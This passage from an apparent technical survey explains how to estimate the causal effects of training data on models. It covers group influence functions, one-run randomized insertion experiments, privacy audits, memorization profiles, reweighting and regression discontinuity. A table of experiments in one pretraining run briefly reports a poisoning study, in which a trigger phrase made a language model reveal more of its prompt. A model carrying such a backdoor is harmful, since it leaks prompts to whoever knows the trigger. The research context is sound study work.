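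(sum of the k influences) / (1 − kh).

If h = 0.04, removing 10 copies has 1.7 times the effect given by the sum of their individual influences, and removing 20 copies has 5 times the effect given by the sum. Each copy helps hold the parameters in place, and an influence function measures this resistance with all the copies present. As copies are removed, the resistance weakens, so each further removal moves the parameters more. The correction is largest when few other examples support the same prediction. The ranking of groups can also fail in this case, and Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data on which the summed influence and the approximate effect had opposite signs.

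When a developer adds redundant examples instead of removing them, the sum overestimates the group's effect, as it did for the two lawn pictures.

*Datamodels* tested whether sums of average effects predict how neural networks change when groups of training images are removed. For groups of 10 to 1,280 images, the correlation between the predicted changes in the margin and the results of retraining was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on FMoW. The researchers also used the estimates to look for the smallest group whose removal would make the model misclassify a test image. For about half of 300 random CIFAR-10 test images, they estimated that removing 250 training images or fewer, at most 0.5% of the data, would be enough. Retraining confirmed that removing the selected group was enough for over 90% of the 300 images. The sums are therefore useful for finding influential groups, but a high correlation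 across all kinds of groups could hide large errors for groups of near-duplicates.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, tested this harder case by building groups of very similar examples for six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression on handwritten digits to a neural network on CIFAR-10. The rank correlation between summed influences and the effects measured by retraining was strong for the digits but close to zero in the hardest settings. Adding a term for interactions between pairs of examples raised the correlation in every setting, by up to 0.67.

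The new term accounts for the curvature of the target. Suppose that, to first order, adding one copy lowers the test loss by 1, and that the curvature is 0.2. For k copies, the corrected change is −k + 0.2k²/2, so adding five copies would lower the loss by 2.5, compared with 5 for the simple sum. The method still assumes that the shifts in the parameters add up. For a target that is linear in the parameters, such as the margin of a linear classifier, the new term is zero even for exact duplicates. The method therefore misses the effect that Koh and colleagues' formula describes.

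A group's total effect can also hide differences among its members. Koh and colleagues studied crowd workers who wrote examples for a language task, and found that workers whose examples improved performance on some genres of text lowered it on others. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) divide a group into clusters whose contributions add up to the original estimate, which reveals opposing effects that can cancel in the sum.

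A group effect needs careful interpretation even when it is correct. In a second case study, Koh and colleagues studied hand-written rules for labelling medical text automatically. Rules that labelled more examples had more influence, but more accurate rules did not. Each rule assigned only positive or only negative labels, so removing one also changed the class balance. This explains at least part of the link between the number of examples and influence, and they do not present the link as causal.

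### Redundancy in language-model attribution

When training examples overlap, scoring each one individually can be a misleading way to select fine-tuning data. Heo and colleagues chose 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, then measured the model's performance on seven tasks. Choosing the examples with the highest individual influence gave an average score of 57.3, compared with 63.0 for random selection. Penalizing overlap with examples already chosen raised the average to 66.9. Selection by individual influence did worse than random selection on six of the seven tasks, but about two-thirds of the gap in the averages came from one of them, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K.

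In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on invented facts that it could not have learned before. They varied redundancy by supporting each fact with between 1 and 50 differently worded documents. For a fact with N supporting documents, they measured recall as the share of those documents that ranked in the top N by attribution score.

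In one of the two tasks, the model learned invented functions that always return the same value. Increasing the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50 reduced TRAK's recall from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and reduced the recall of EK-FAC, an approximation to influence functions, from 0.70 to 0.45. BM25, a search method that matches words, performed well throughout because the documents contained distinctive names.

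A method can have low recall even if it estimates the effect of each document accurately. If 50 documents teach the same fact, each may have a leave-one-out effect close to zero, so an accurate estimate of that effect may not rank them first. But Yu and colleagues found that the gradients contained information about the supporting documents. The usual training loss gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts confidently. At a predicted probability of 0.99, its gradient is 1% as large as the gradient of the log-odds. Averaging over a whole document then dilutes the contribution of the few tokens that state the fact. In one test with 50 documents per fact and misleading documents added, switching to log-odds and keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised the recall of a simple gradient method from 0.01 to 1.00.

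Recall measures whether a method finds the documents that state a fact, not how much those documents affect the model. To test their effect, Yu and colleagues also removed the highest-ranked documents as a group and retrained the model, using an existing fact-tracing benchmark. When they removed the most documents, switching to log-odds increased the drop in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and using both changes increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. The revised scores were therefore better at finding groups of documents that matter together, but the experiment did not measure what each document contributed.

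## Testing many examples in a single training run

Removing a group of documents and retraining takes at least one extra run, and a developer who pretrains a large language model may be able to afford only the run that produces the final model. That run can still contain a randomized experiment. The developer prepares a few thousand documents that are not in the training data and flips a coin for each one to decide whether to insert it. After training, the developer compares the model's outputs on the inserted documents with its outputs on the withheld ones.

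### What the comparison estimates

Suppose the developer prepares 2,000 short documents and flips a coin for each to decide whether to insert it into the training data. The outcome for each document is the average log-likelihood per token that the final model gives it. If the mean is −2.1 for the inserted documents and −2.6 for the withheld ones, inserting a document raised its log-likelihood by an estimated 0.5 on average. Before training, the two groups differ only by chance, so differences in topic or difficulty don't bias the estimate.

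The 0.5 is a population average effect, not the effect of any one document. An inserted document with a score of −1.0 may have had a large effect, or it may be an easy text that the model would have predicted well without training on it. With enough documents, the developer can estimate separate averages for subgroups, such as long and short documents.

The outcome can also be the model's output on a separate target that the developer gives each document before training, such as a question about an invented person whom only that document describes. But a target that all the documents share, such as the margin on the new fox photograph, still gives only one output per run.

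Some documents are much easier to predict than others, which adds noise to the estimate. The developer can remove much of this noise by subtracting from each document's score its score under a reference model trained on none of the 2,000 documents. If this cuts the standard deviation of the outcomes from 1 to 0.3, the standard error of the estimated effect falls from 0.045 to 0.013. Both standard errors are calculated as if the outcomes were independent, but outcomes for documents that share a model are not.

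### Why randomization alone is not enough

The 2,000 documents share one set of weights, so they can interfere with one another. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (Bhadra and Schweinberger, 2025) describes how researchers represent interference among people with a graph linking those who affect one another. In a training run, as Even and colleagues point out, the graph links every document to every other, and nobody observes how strong the links are.

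Interference can change what the comparison estimates. Suppose the 2,000 documents form 1,000 pairs of near-duplicates, and training on either member of a pair raises the log-likelihood of both by 1. All the inserted documents gain 1. Half of the withheld documents also gain 1 because their partners were inserted, so the withheld documents gain 0.5 on average. The estimated effect is therefore 0.5, although inserting any one of these documents alone would have an effect of 1.

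Interference can also make the estimate unreliable. Suppose one unusual document disrupts training so badly that the model retains nothing from the others. When that document is left out, inserting any other document raises the inserted document's log-likelihood by 1. The average effect over the coin flips is about 0.5, but any single run gives an estimate close to 0 or 1. Preparing two million documents wouldn't help, because the coin flip for the disruptive document would still decide the result. This example is extreme, but *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) mentions a finding that individual texts can cause spikes in a language model's training loss.

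### How far one run can be from the true average

Even and colleagues compare two ways of evaluating membership inference attacks. In the multi-run regime, the evaluator trains a separate model for each record and flips a coin to decide whether to add that record to a fixed dataset. This is a randomized trial without interference. In the one-run regime, the evaluator trains a single model and flips a coin for each record, which makes it a randomized trial with interference.

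To define an effect in the one-run regime, they use the marginal potential outcome of record i,

Yᵢ(a) = Yᵢ(A₁, …, Aᵢ₋₁, a, Aᵢ₊₁, …, Aₙ).

Here a is 1 if record i is included and 0 if it isn't, and coin flips decide which of the other records are included. The estimand is the mean of Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0) over the records and the other records' coin flips. It is 0.5 for the near-duplicate pairs, but the multi-run regime would give 1 because it adds only one document at a time. The two regimes therefore measure the same effect only if interference between the inserted records is negligible.

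Randomization makes the one-run effect identifiable, but estimating it from one run requires the training procedure to be stable. Even and colleagues describe stability with two constants:

- α is the most that replacing one training example can change the model's average loss on a fresh example.
- β is the most that replacing one training example can change the loss on any other training example.

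They take the negative loss as the outcome and assume that outcomes lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − Ce⁻ᵗ, where C is a constant and the analyst chooses t, the error of the difference in means is then at most a constant times

√(t/n) + √(ntα²) + √(ntβ²).

The proof has three steps:

1. For a given trained model, the withheld records' scores are independent draws, since these records had no part in training. Their mean is within about √(t/n) of the model's average score on fresh records.
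2. That average depends on which records went into the run. Replacing one of them moves it by at most α. The changes from n independent records partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk, so together they move it by about α√(nt).
3. The inserted records' scores are not independent, because the model trained on all of them. Replacing one record moves the loss on each of the others by at most β, which adds a deviation of about β√(nt) to the ordinary sampling noise.

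To see how much stability this requires, suppose we ignore the constants and set t = 1 and n = 1,000. The sampling term is then 0.03. The second term adds only 0.003 if α is 0.0001, but it adds 0.3 if α is 0.01, and the bound is then not very informative. More records don't always improve the bound. With α fixed at 0.001 and β at zero, the sum is smallest at n = 1,000 and grows as n increases further.

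In regularized convex problems, such as ridge regression, α is of order 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. The second term is then at most about 1/√N. Neural networks have no such guarantee in general, but Even and colleagues cite a result that gives nearly the same rate for gradient descent with early stopping and a sufficiently smooth loss. β is zero if the model fits every training example perfectly, and small if it nearly does. A language model that makes one pass over its data usually doesn't come close to a perfect fit, so β would have to be small for another reason. β also covers the worst case, so a single pair of near-duplicates can make it large.

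The bound doesn't account for the choice of seed. A procedure could fit its training data perfectly but have a loss on fresh examples of 0.2 with half of the seeds and 0.8 with the other half, whatever the training data. Both constants would be zero because α averages over seeds, but a single run would estimate the effect as 0.2 or 0.8 when the average effect is 0.5. It is therefore safer to read the theorem as a statement about one fixed seed, with α measured for that seed.

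Even and colleagues also prove that the average effect itself is close to zero when the model has few parameters compared with n and α is small enough. Such a model, for example a linear model with ten parameters and 100,000 records, cannot fit individual records, so its loss is about the same on included and withheld ones. The data can still affect the model without producing a difference between the two groups.

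The experiments compared the regimes using linear regressions on synthetic data. The multi-run version trained 400 models, half of them with one extra record. The one-run version trained a single model on 2,000 records and compared them with 2,000 fresh records from the same distribution, which serves the same purpose as flipping a coin to decide whether to include each record. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a random included record scores higher than a random excluded one, with the spread over 100 repetitions. DP-SGD protects privacy during training by limiting each example's contribution and adding noise.

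| Training procedure | Multi-run AUC | One-run AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, 2,500 features | 0.561 ± 0.016 | 0.561 ± 0.019 |
| DP-SGD, 400 features | 0.504 ± 0.018 | 0.503 ± 0.017 |

The agreement is close, but Even and colleagues chose procedures that satisfy both stability conditions, and independently drawn synthetic records contain no near-duplicates. The comparison therefore confirms the theory where it should apply, but is weak evidence about large neural networks trained on web text.

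### Auditing privacy with one run

The one-run design comes from research on differential privacy. A training procedure is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. (The usual definition also allows a small additive term, δ.) A proof gives an upper bound on ε, and an audit gives a lower bound from experiments. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, the proof or the code has a mistake.

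Earlier audits needed hundreds of training runs. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) proved that one is enough to get a valid bound. For each of a set of examples, called canaries, the auditor flips a coin to decide whether to include it in the training data. The auditor then trains one model, scores each canary, and guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not. The auditor can decline to guess about the rest. If the procedure is ε-differentially private, each guess is correct with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Suppose the auditor gets 800 of 1,000 guesses right. Ignoring δ, the paper's formula gives a lower bound on ε of about 1.16 with 95% confidence.

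This result doesn't assume that interference is weak. Differential privacy limits how accurate the guesses can be no matter how the canaries affect one another, so the lower bound remains valid, though interference can make the guesses less accurate and the bound less informative. In a test where the auditor could see all the intermediate weights of an image classifier trained by DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, Steinke and colleagues obtained a lower bound of 1.8 when the theoretical upper bound was 4. The gap could come from interference, a weak guessing rule or an upper bound that is too high, and the audit results aren't enough to separate these causes.

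An attribution study has less freedom than a privacy audit because it must estimate the effect, and interference can make that estimate too high or too low. Auditors also often design canaries to be easy to detect, so a large bound on ε doesn't imply a large average effect for ordinary documents.

### Ten experiments in one pretraining run

Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in a single training run. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open language model with 1.5 billion parameters, for 100,000 steps on 210 billion tokens. The experiments together changed 3.7 billion of those tokens, or 1.8%. The run took 15 days on eight graphics processors.

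| Experiment | Tokens changed | Purpose or result |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge acquisition | 26 million | The model answered 25% of questions about invented facts correctly |
| Mathematical reasoning | 180 million | Accuracy rose on similar problems, including some harder than those in training |
| Benchmark contamination* | 106 million | Repeating leaked questions 4 times raised accuracy on them by about 1 point, and 144 times by 19 points |
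| Memorization patterns* | 246 million | Inserted secrets made of rare tokens leaked most |
| Verbatim memorization* | 1.1 billion | The model completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word without having seen them verbatim |
| Gaussian watermarks | 210 million | Noise added to the inputs remained detectable |
| Poisoning* | 235 million | A trigger phrase made the model reveal more of its prompt |
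| Forgetting curves* | 19 million | The model lost much of what it had gained from a batch |
| MUSE-News | 152 million | Adds news articles for research on unlearning |
| Random replacements | 1.5 billion | Swaps in other text from the same source |

The asterisks mark replications of earlier studies. Bordt and Pawelczyk also trained models with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters on the same modified data. The effects generally grew with model size, and only models with at least 546 million parameters learned the reasoning task.

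The comparison model was the original OLMo-2-1B, which had the same initial parameters and learning-rate schedule and trained on the same batches apart from the insertions. The two runs share a seed, so comparing them measures the combined effect of all ten experiments on that seed. Attributing a change in one outcome to one experiment requires that the other nine not affect that outcome.

Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiments independent if the distribution of each one's outcome doesn't depend on which of the others are in the run. This is a no-interference assumption that treats each experiment as a unit, so documents within an experiment can still interfere with one another. For example, the thousands of secrets in the memorization experiment could still affect one another.

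They tested whether the experiments were independent by continuing to train a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B for a few steps. In each run, they replaced about 1% of the data with text from one experiment and measured the outcomes of all the experiments. This gives a table with a row for each experiment and a column for each outcome, where the entries off the diagonal show interference. Another row shows the outcomes when all the experiments are present together.

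To check that the test could detect interference, they first applied it to benchmarks they expected to overlap. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. Among the ten experiments, they found no significant effects of one experiment on another's results. They note that the test isn't suitable for the verbatim memorization experiment.

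The high dose makes strong interactions easier to find, but a few extra training steps may not show how experiments interact over 100,000 steps. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) warn in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that continuing from a checkpoint can measure a different effect than retraining would. For example, fine-tuning for several passes tends to overestimate how much a model leaks from text it saw once early in pretraining.

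The five successful replications are further evidence against interference, because the original studies used separate runs. However, Bordt and Pawelczyk aimed to reproduce the findings, not the exact effect sizes. Benchmark contamination had smaller effects than in the original study, which they attribute to forgetting. Interference or the use of a different model could also change the size of an effect without reversing the finding, so the replications rule out severe interference but not moderate interference.

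The insertions barely changed the model's overall performance. The final validation loss was 2.6100 with the experiments and 2.6088 without them. Accuracy on 10,000 benchmark questions that the experiments did not modify was 55.15% with them and 55.51% without. This is useful to a developer worried about damaging an expensive model, but it is weaker evidence about interference, since two small sets of documents could affect each other strongly without changing the average loss over 200 million tokens of validation text.

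The knowledge-acquisition experiment needs separate analysis because its insertions depended on what the model had learned. Every 1,000 steps, an algorithm checked how well the model had learned the invented facts and adjusted how often they appeared. Facts that are hard to learn could therefore appear more often, so simply comparing facts by how often they appeared might suggest that repetition makes learning worse. If another experiment affected the results of these checks, it would also change the data inserted later.

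Few open pretraining runs contain planned experiments. Bordt and Pawelczyk name Apertus, a language model from 2025, as one that does. *Hubble* (2025) is a suite of models built for studying memorization, with 1.2 billion or 8.3 billion parameters and 100 billion or 500 billion training tokens. Researchers can therefore test whether an effect depends on model size or on the amount of other text. The models also differ in ability. On MMLU, where guessing gives about 25%, the larger model scored 28.0% after 100 billion tokens and 53.9% after 500 billion.

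### Checking for interference

The developer can do part of this check without extra runs, because the coin flips also randomize whether each document's neighbours are included. Before training, the developer pairs each document with the one most similar to it, then splits the withheld documents by whether their partner was included. In the example with near-duplicate pairs, the averages of the two groups would differ by 1. With 1,000 withheld documents and a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of this difference is about 0.02. The comparison detects interference between similar documents, but not a disruption that affects all documents.

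A reference model trained with the same seed and no insertions shows how the inserted documents affect the withheld ones, because any average difference in the withheld documents' scores between the two models comes from the insertions. This effect doesn't always distort the comparison between inserted and withheld documents. If all the documents share an unusual format, learning it might raise every score by 0.2, which cancels in the comparison. The near-duplicates do distort it, because including one of a pair raises the other's score if the other is withheld but adds nothing if it is already in the run.

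Varying the number of inserted documents tests whether they weaken one another's effects. Suppose the estimated effect is 0.5 with 2,000 documents and 0.8 with a random 200 of them. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error for the smaller set is about 0.04, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It suggests that some documents in the larger set substitute for one another. *UniAud* (2025) reports a related pattern in privacy auditing, where one-run audits lose power as the number of inserted examples grows.

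Choosing dissimilar documents reduces the problem in advance. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, work out the case of least-squares regression. If x₁ and x₂ are the features of two canaries, including the first changes the loss on the second by

γ x₁ᵀK⁻¹x₂,

where K = XᵀX summarizes the features of the other training data and γ is a number that depends on the canaries and the fitted model. If K is 100 times the identity matrix, the canaries (1, 0) and (0, 1) don't interfere at all, while two canaries at (1, 0) give γ/100. For neural networks, Dagréou and colleagues apply the same idea to the features that feed the last layer. They start from examples that have a large estimated influence on their own score and little on the others', then adjust them further. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this reduced interference and gave higher estimates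 of leakage than earlier methods of designing canaries.

Selecting documents this way changes the estimand. The average effect of 2,000 distinctive, easily memorized documents may be much larger than that of 2,000 ordinary ones. A developer who wants to know about ordinary web pages should choose a random sample of pages and either remove only the near-duplicates or use a single coin flip to include or exclude each group of near-duplicates.

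Finally, the developer can repeat a few insertions in separate runs. Inserting 20 randomly chosen documents one at a time takes 20 runs plus a shared reference run. If the individual effects have a standard deviation of 0.3, their mean has a standard error of about 0.07, which is precise enough to distinguish a mean effect of 0.5 from one of 0.8. For a large language model, the developer may only be able to do this with a smaller model or a shorter run.

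Repeating the whole design with new coin flips and a new seed takes only one more run, and it tests for shared errors that the usual standard error misses. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.013, the two estimates should differ by less than 0.04 about 95% of the time. A larger difference means that the documents' outcomes moved together, because of interference or the seed. Agreement is weaker evidence that there are no shared errors, because two runs would agree half the time in the example of the document that disrupts training.

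## Estimating effects from runs nobody randomized

Many questions about training data concern models that already exist. Their developers chose the data by crawling websites, filtering pages and stopping at some date, not by randomizing. An analyst can compare texts inside and outside the training data, but needs an assumption in place of the randomization that would have made the two groups comparable.

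The crudest assumption is that the missing outcome is zero. Researchers often call a passage memorized if the model can complete it word for word from its opening. Lesci and colleagues point out that this measures the effect of training on the passage only if the model could not have completed it without that training. That is reasonable for a long, unusual passage, but less so for a short or simple one. For instance, Bordt and Pawelczyk's model completed most of the sequences in one test set, although it had never seen them verbatim.

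### Comparing changes during training

Developers often train large language models on only one pass through the data, and some publish checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. Checkpoints saved before step 40,000 have therefore not been trained on the batch used at that step. Lesci and colleagues use this fact to estimate memorization with difference-in-differences, an econometric method that compares how two groups change over time.

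Let Y_c(x; g) be the log-likelihood that the checkpoint at step c gives passage x if training uses x at step g, and let Y_c(x; ∞) be the log-likelihood if training never uses x. The average effect on the passages used at step g is

τ(g, c) = E[Y_c(x; g) − Y_c(x; ∞)].

The memorisation profile is the table of these effects for every step g and checkpoint c. Each row gives the effects for one batch, from the checkpoint right after the model trains on it to the end of training.

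Suppose a model has the following average log-likelihoods per token just before and just after it trains on a batch.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained batch | −3.00 | −2.70 | 0.30 |
| Held-out text | −3.10 | −2.95 | 0.15 |
| Gap | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The raw gap after training is 0.25, but the batch was already 0.10 ahead because its text was easier to predict. The corrected effect is the increase in the gap, 0.15. This calculation relies on two assumptions:

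1. **Parallel trends.** Without training on the batch, its average score would have changed by the same amount as the held-out text's, from −3.00 to −2.85.
2. **No anticipation.** Training on the batch has no effect before it happens, so the −3.00 is also the score that the batch would have had if training never used it.

The effect is −2.70 − (−2.85) = 0.15. The no-anticipation assumption is hard to violate if the developer fixed the order of the data in advance. The parallel-trends assumption allows the held-out text to be harder than the batch, as long as the model would improve on both at the same rate without training on the batch. This helps when, for example, a developer has removed duplicates from the training data but not from the held-out data.

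If the developer drew both texts at random from the same source, the raw gap is also unbiased, but the corrected estimate is usually more precise. When a passage's scores before and after have correlation ρ, the variance of the corrected estimate is 2(1 − ρ) times that of the raw gap, or one-tenth as large at ρ = 0.95.

Parallel trends can fail if the texts differ in content. Suppose the batch contains more code than the held-out text, and the model is improving quickly at code. The model's score on the batch might then have risen by 0.25 without training on it, and the true effect would be only 0.05. The analyst can look for diverging trends in earlier checkpoints, but trends that were parallel before step g could still diverge afterwards. The assumption also depends on the scale, because when log-likelihoods rise in parallel, the corresponding probabilities generally don't.

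König and colleagues add that interference between texts has received little discussion in studies of this kind. If two halves of one article were in the same batch, training on either half would raise the other's score more than that of unrelated held-out text. Difference-in-differences would count this extra rise as memorization of that other half.

### Memorization in the Pythia models

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a suite of eight language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They analysed the first pass over the data, which took 95,000 steps. The developers had saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so the researchers treated all the batches between consecutive checkpoints as one group. They sampled 100 sequences from each group, 14,300 in total including some from the start of a second pass, and compared them with 2,000 held-out sequences.

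Memorization right after training on a text was strongest early in the run and followed the learning rate, which rose briefly and then declined. Larger models retained more of it, and the 70-million-parameter model showed no persistent memorization. In the other models, the effect levelled off about 25,000 steps after training on the text. At the end of the pass, the most recent groups had the largest effects, while many earlier groups had no statistically significant effect. Lesci and colleagues therefore suggest putting text that a model should learn from but not memorize into early batches.

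A statistically insignificant estimate is weak evidence of complete forgetting, because each group's estimate comes from only 100 sequences. The effect of the learning rate is also hard to separate from the effect of how recently the model saw the text. Later batches are both more recent and followed by smaller updates, and all the models used the same kind of schedule. Lesci and colleagues propose that high learning rates overwrite earlier information, but testing this would require runs with different schedules.

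The profiles were similar across model sizes, and the 410-million-parameter model's profile predicted the 12-billion-parameter model's well. The profiles of the two smallest models predicted it less well, possibly because their training was unstable. Some of the agreement could come from the data, since all the models trained on the same text in the same order.

### Reweighting texts that differ

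An outside evaluator who has only the finished model often has to compare texts from before and after the training cutoff, even though the two groups differ in ways that confound the comparison. Even and colleagues call this the zero-run regime. They correct for these differences by giving more weight to the comparison texts that resemble the training texts.

The evaluator collects n₁ members (texts in the training data) and some non-members, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. For a text with features x, the classifier estimates the propensity score π(x), the probability that such a text in the combined sample is a member. The estimated effect is

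(1/n₁) × [sum of the members' scores − sum of the non-members' scores × π(x)/(1 − π(x))].

The weight π(x)/(1 − π(x)) is the ratio of members to non-members among texts with features x. In this invented example, training on a text raises its score by 0.1.

| Style | Members | Non-members | Score without training | Weight of each non-member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 800 | 200 | −2.0 | 4 |
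| Informal | 200 | 800 | −3.0 | 0.25 |

The members average −2.1 and the non-members −2.8, a raw gap of 0.7. After weighting, the 200 formal non-members count as 800 and the 800 informal ones count as 200. The non-members' weighted average is −2.2, so the corrected effect is 0.1. This is the average effect for the members, because the weights make the non-members resemble them.

The correction requires overlap, so every kind of member text must also occur among the non-members. The features must include everything that both differs between the groups and affects the score. If the members have cleaner formatting and the classifier only counts words, the correction will miss the effect of formatting.

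Even and colleagues extend their one-run theorem to this estimator. Their error bound adds a term for errors in the estimated weights, and the sampling error grows as the largest propensity score approaches 1. At a score of 0.99, one non-member has a weight of 99, so a few texts can determine the result. The evaluator can instead fit a regression that predicts non-members' scores from their features, and use it to predict what members would have scored if the model had not trained on them. A doubly robust estimator combines this regression with the weights and is consistent if either the regression or the propensity model is correct. Both alternatives still require overlap.

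### How well the correction works

Even and colleagues tested the correction on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They added noise to 10% of the members and 90% of the non-members, then compared the scores of a membership inference attack. They also fine-tuned Pythia-70m on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration and used titles from the second Trump administration as non-members. In both experiments, the reference used non-members from the same distribution as the members.

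| Experiment | Raw AUC | Corrected AUC | Reference AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuned Pythia-70m | above 0.95 | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |

The correction removed most of the bias in both cases. CIFAR-10 is the easier test, because the researchers created the difference between the groups and put both clean and noisy images in each. The White House titles differ in ways nobody designed, so they are better evidence that the method can work on real text.

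A further check used linear regression trained with differential privacy, which limits how well any membership attack can perform. The raw results exceeded that limit, so they had to be wrong, while the corrected results stayed within it.

The results on the pretrained Pythia-12b are harder to interpret. Even and colleagues compared members and non-members in six collections of text, using word counts to estimate the propensity scores. For arXiv papers, PubMed Central papers and GitHub code, the correction removed most of the attack's apparent success. They conclude that there was little real memorization, which agrees with earlier research. But members and non-members were easiest to tell apart in these collections, so overlap was weakest and the corrected estimates are less reliable.

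### When the classifier separates the groups perfectly

If a classifier can correctly identify every member and non-member, overlap fails. Each non-member then has a propensity score of 0 and a weight of 0. In the example with formal and informal texts, the formula would give the members' average score, −2.1, as the "effect" of training, which again assumes that the missing outcome is zero. Software that rescales the weights to add up to n₁ would have to divide by zero.

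Collecting more texts of the same kinds would not help. A regression would still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating from the non-members to texts unlike any of them. Two regressions could fit the non-members equally well and predict very different scores for the members.

Perfect separation on a small sample can also come from overfitting. In that case, Even and colleagues suggest fitting the classifier on one half of the data, using it to weight the other half, and then swapping the halves. If the groups still separate, the evaluator could remove features that have no effect on the score. For example, a classifier might rely on the date printed at the top of each page, which has little to do with how predictable the rest of the text is. The evaluator can reasonably leave out the date, but has to justify the claim that it doesn't affect the score.

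If some members have no similar non-members, one option is to drop those members and report the effect for the rest. The safest option is to find different non-members, such as pages from before the cutoff that the developer left out at random. Both are better than using a weaker classifier, which makes the weights look stable without making the texts comparable.

### Using an arbitrary cutoff

A strict inclusion rule also destroys overlap, but it can be useful if the cutoff is arbitrary. In a regression discontinuity design, the analyst compares units just above the cutoff with units just below it. The analyst assumes that, without the treatment, the average outcome would change smoothly across the cutoff.

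*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to a language model's vocabulary. A tokenizer splits text into pieces called subwords, and "hello" may become one subword or two, "he" and "llo". Common algorithms build the vocabulary one subword at a time and stop at a chosen size, such as 32,000. A subword ranked 31,990th is probably similar to one ranked 32,010th, but only the first is in the vocabulary. Comparing all included subwords with all excluded ones would be misleading, because the algorithm tends to include frequent subwords.

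The outcome is the log-probability the model gives a subword's characters, averaged over the contexts where they occur. In models with under 100 million parameters, being in the vocabulary raised this by up to 2.88 with a byte-pair encoding tokenizer, making the characters about 17 times as probable. In models with 850 million parameters, the increase was about 1, making the characters about 2.7 times as probable. These effects are for subwords near the cutoff and may differ for very common words. Interference is possible here too, since splitting "hello" gives the model more training on "he" and "llo".

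A developer could use the same design to study a quality filter that keeps every document with a score above 0.70. The developer would fit one line to the final model's log-likelihoods for documents just above 0.70 and another for those just below. If the lines reach −2.60 and −2.75 at the cutoff, training on a document raises its log-likelihood by an estimated 0.15. This estimate would be wrong if the developer had chosen 0.70 to let in one particular website, or if a second cleaning step applied only to documents that passed the filter.

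### Adjusting for known common causes

An analyst may want to know the effect of a pattern in the data rather than of particular documents. For example, a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in" with "Chicago" because the two names often appear together. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) tests three possible explanations for such answers. The model may have memorized the exact sentence, it may choose the object that most often follows the phrase "was born in", or it may choose the object that appears most often with the subject.

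These features of the data are related, so a raw comparison mixes their effects. Elazar and colleagues draw a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and use it to decide which variables to hold fixed. If the variables Z account for all the confounding, the probability of an answer Y after setting a feature to the value x is

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z),

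where the sum runs over all values z. The word "do" marks an intervention, as opposed to an observation that X happens to equal x.

For the second explanation, they hold the exact sentence fixed. The following invented numbers show why this matters.

| Is the object the most common one after the phrase? | Model gives this object, exact sentence in the data | Model gives this object, exact sentence absent |
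|---|---|---|
| yes | 70% | 30% |
| no | 60% | 20% |

Suppose the exact sentence is in the data for 80% of the "yes" facts and 20% of the "no" facts. The model then gives the object for 62% of the "yes" facts and 28% of the "no" facts, a difference of 34 percentage points. If the two groups are equal in size, the exact sentence is present for half of all facts, and the formula gives adjusted rates of 50% for "yes" and 40% for "no", an effect of only 10 points.

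Elazar and colleagues studied 32 pretrained language models and found significant effects of these features. The conclusion depends on the causal graph, which they drew by discussing the variables until they agreed. Each missing arrow is an assumption, and an omitted common cause would bias the results. The intervention is also ambiguous, because changing a count is a treatment with many versions. To make Obama and Chicago appear together more often, someone would have to add sentences, and "Obama lived in Chicago" might not have the same effect as "Obama flew to Chicago".

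### Comparing public models

Researchers can also compare existing models that were trained on different data. *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (2024) does this to find useful training data without training new models. According to König and colleagues, it uses a model's loss on text from a web domain as a proxy for how much of that domain was in the training mix, and compares models by pairwise rank correlations. If the models with lower loss on a domain also score higher on a benchmark, the domain is a candidate for a larger share of the training data.

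Calendar time is a confounder. Suppose five models released in successive years each have a lower loss on physics forums and a higher mathematics score than the one before. The rank correlation between low loss and high scores is perfect, even if the forums contributed nothing and better architectures or more computation raised the scores. The rest of the data mix is another confounder. König and colleagues cite evidence that developers increasingly tune their data to benchmark tasks, so a newer model may have trained on both more physics forums and more practice questions.

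Comparing models of similar age and size would reduce this bias, but there are few large models, and developers often don't disclose their training data. Using loss as a stand-in for that information creates a separate problem, because a model trained on physics textbooks can also predict physics forums well.

Pooling model families makes the correlation more precise but averages over effects that may differ between them. Data from a domain could help models trained on little science and make no difference to the others. König and colleagues describe an alternative in which researchers first fine-tune all the models on data relevant to the benchmark, so that differences in earlier exposure to such data matter less. The comparison then measures how well a model adapts to the task rather than how well it performs after pretraining. Correlations across public models are therefore better for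 choosing which data to test than for estimating the data's effect.

### When the learner affects its later data

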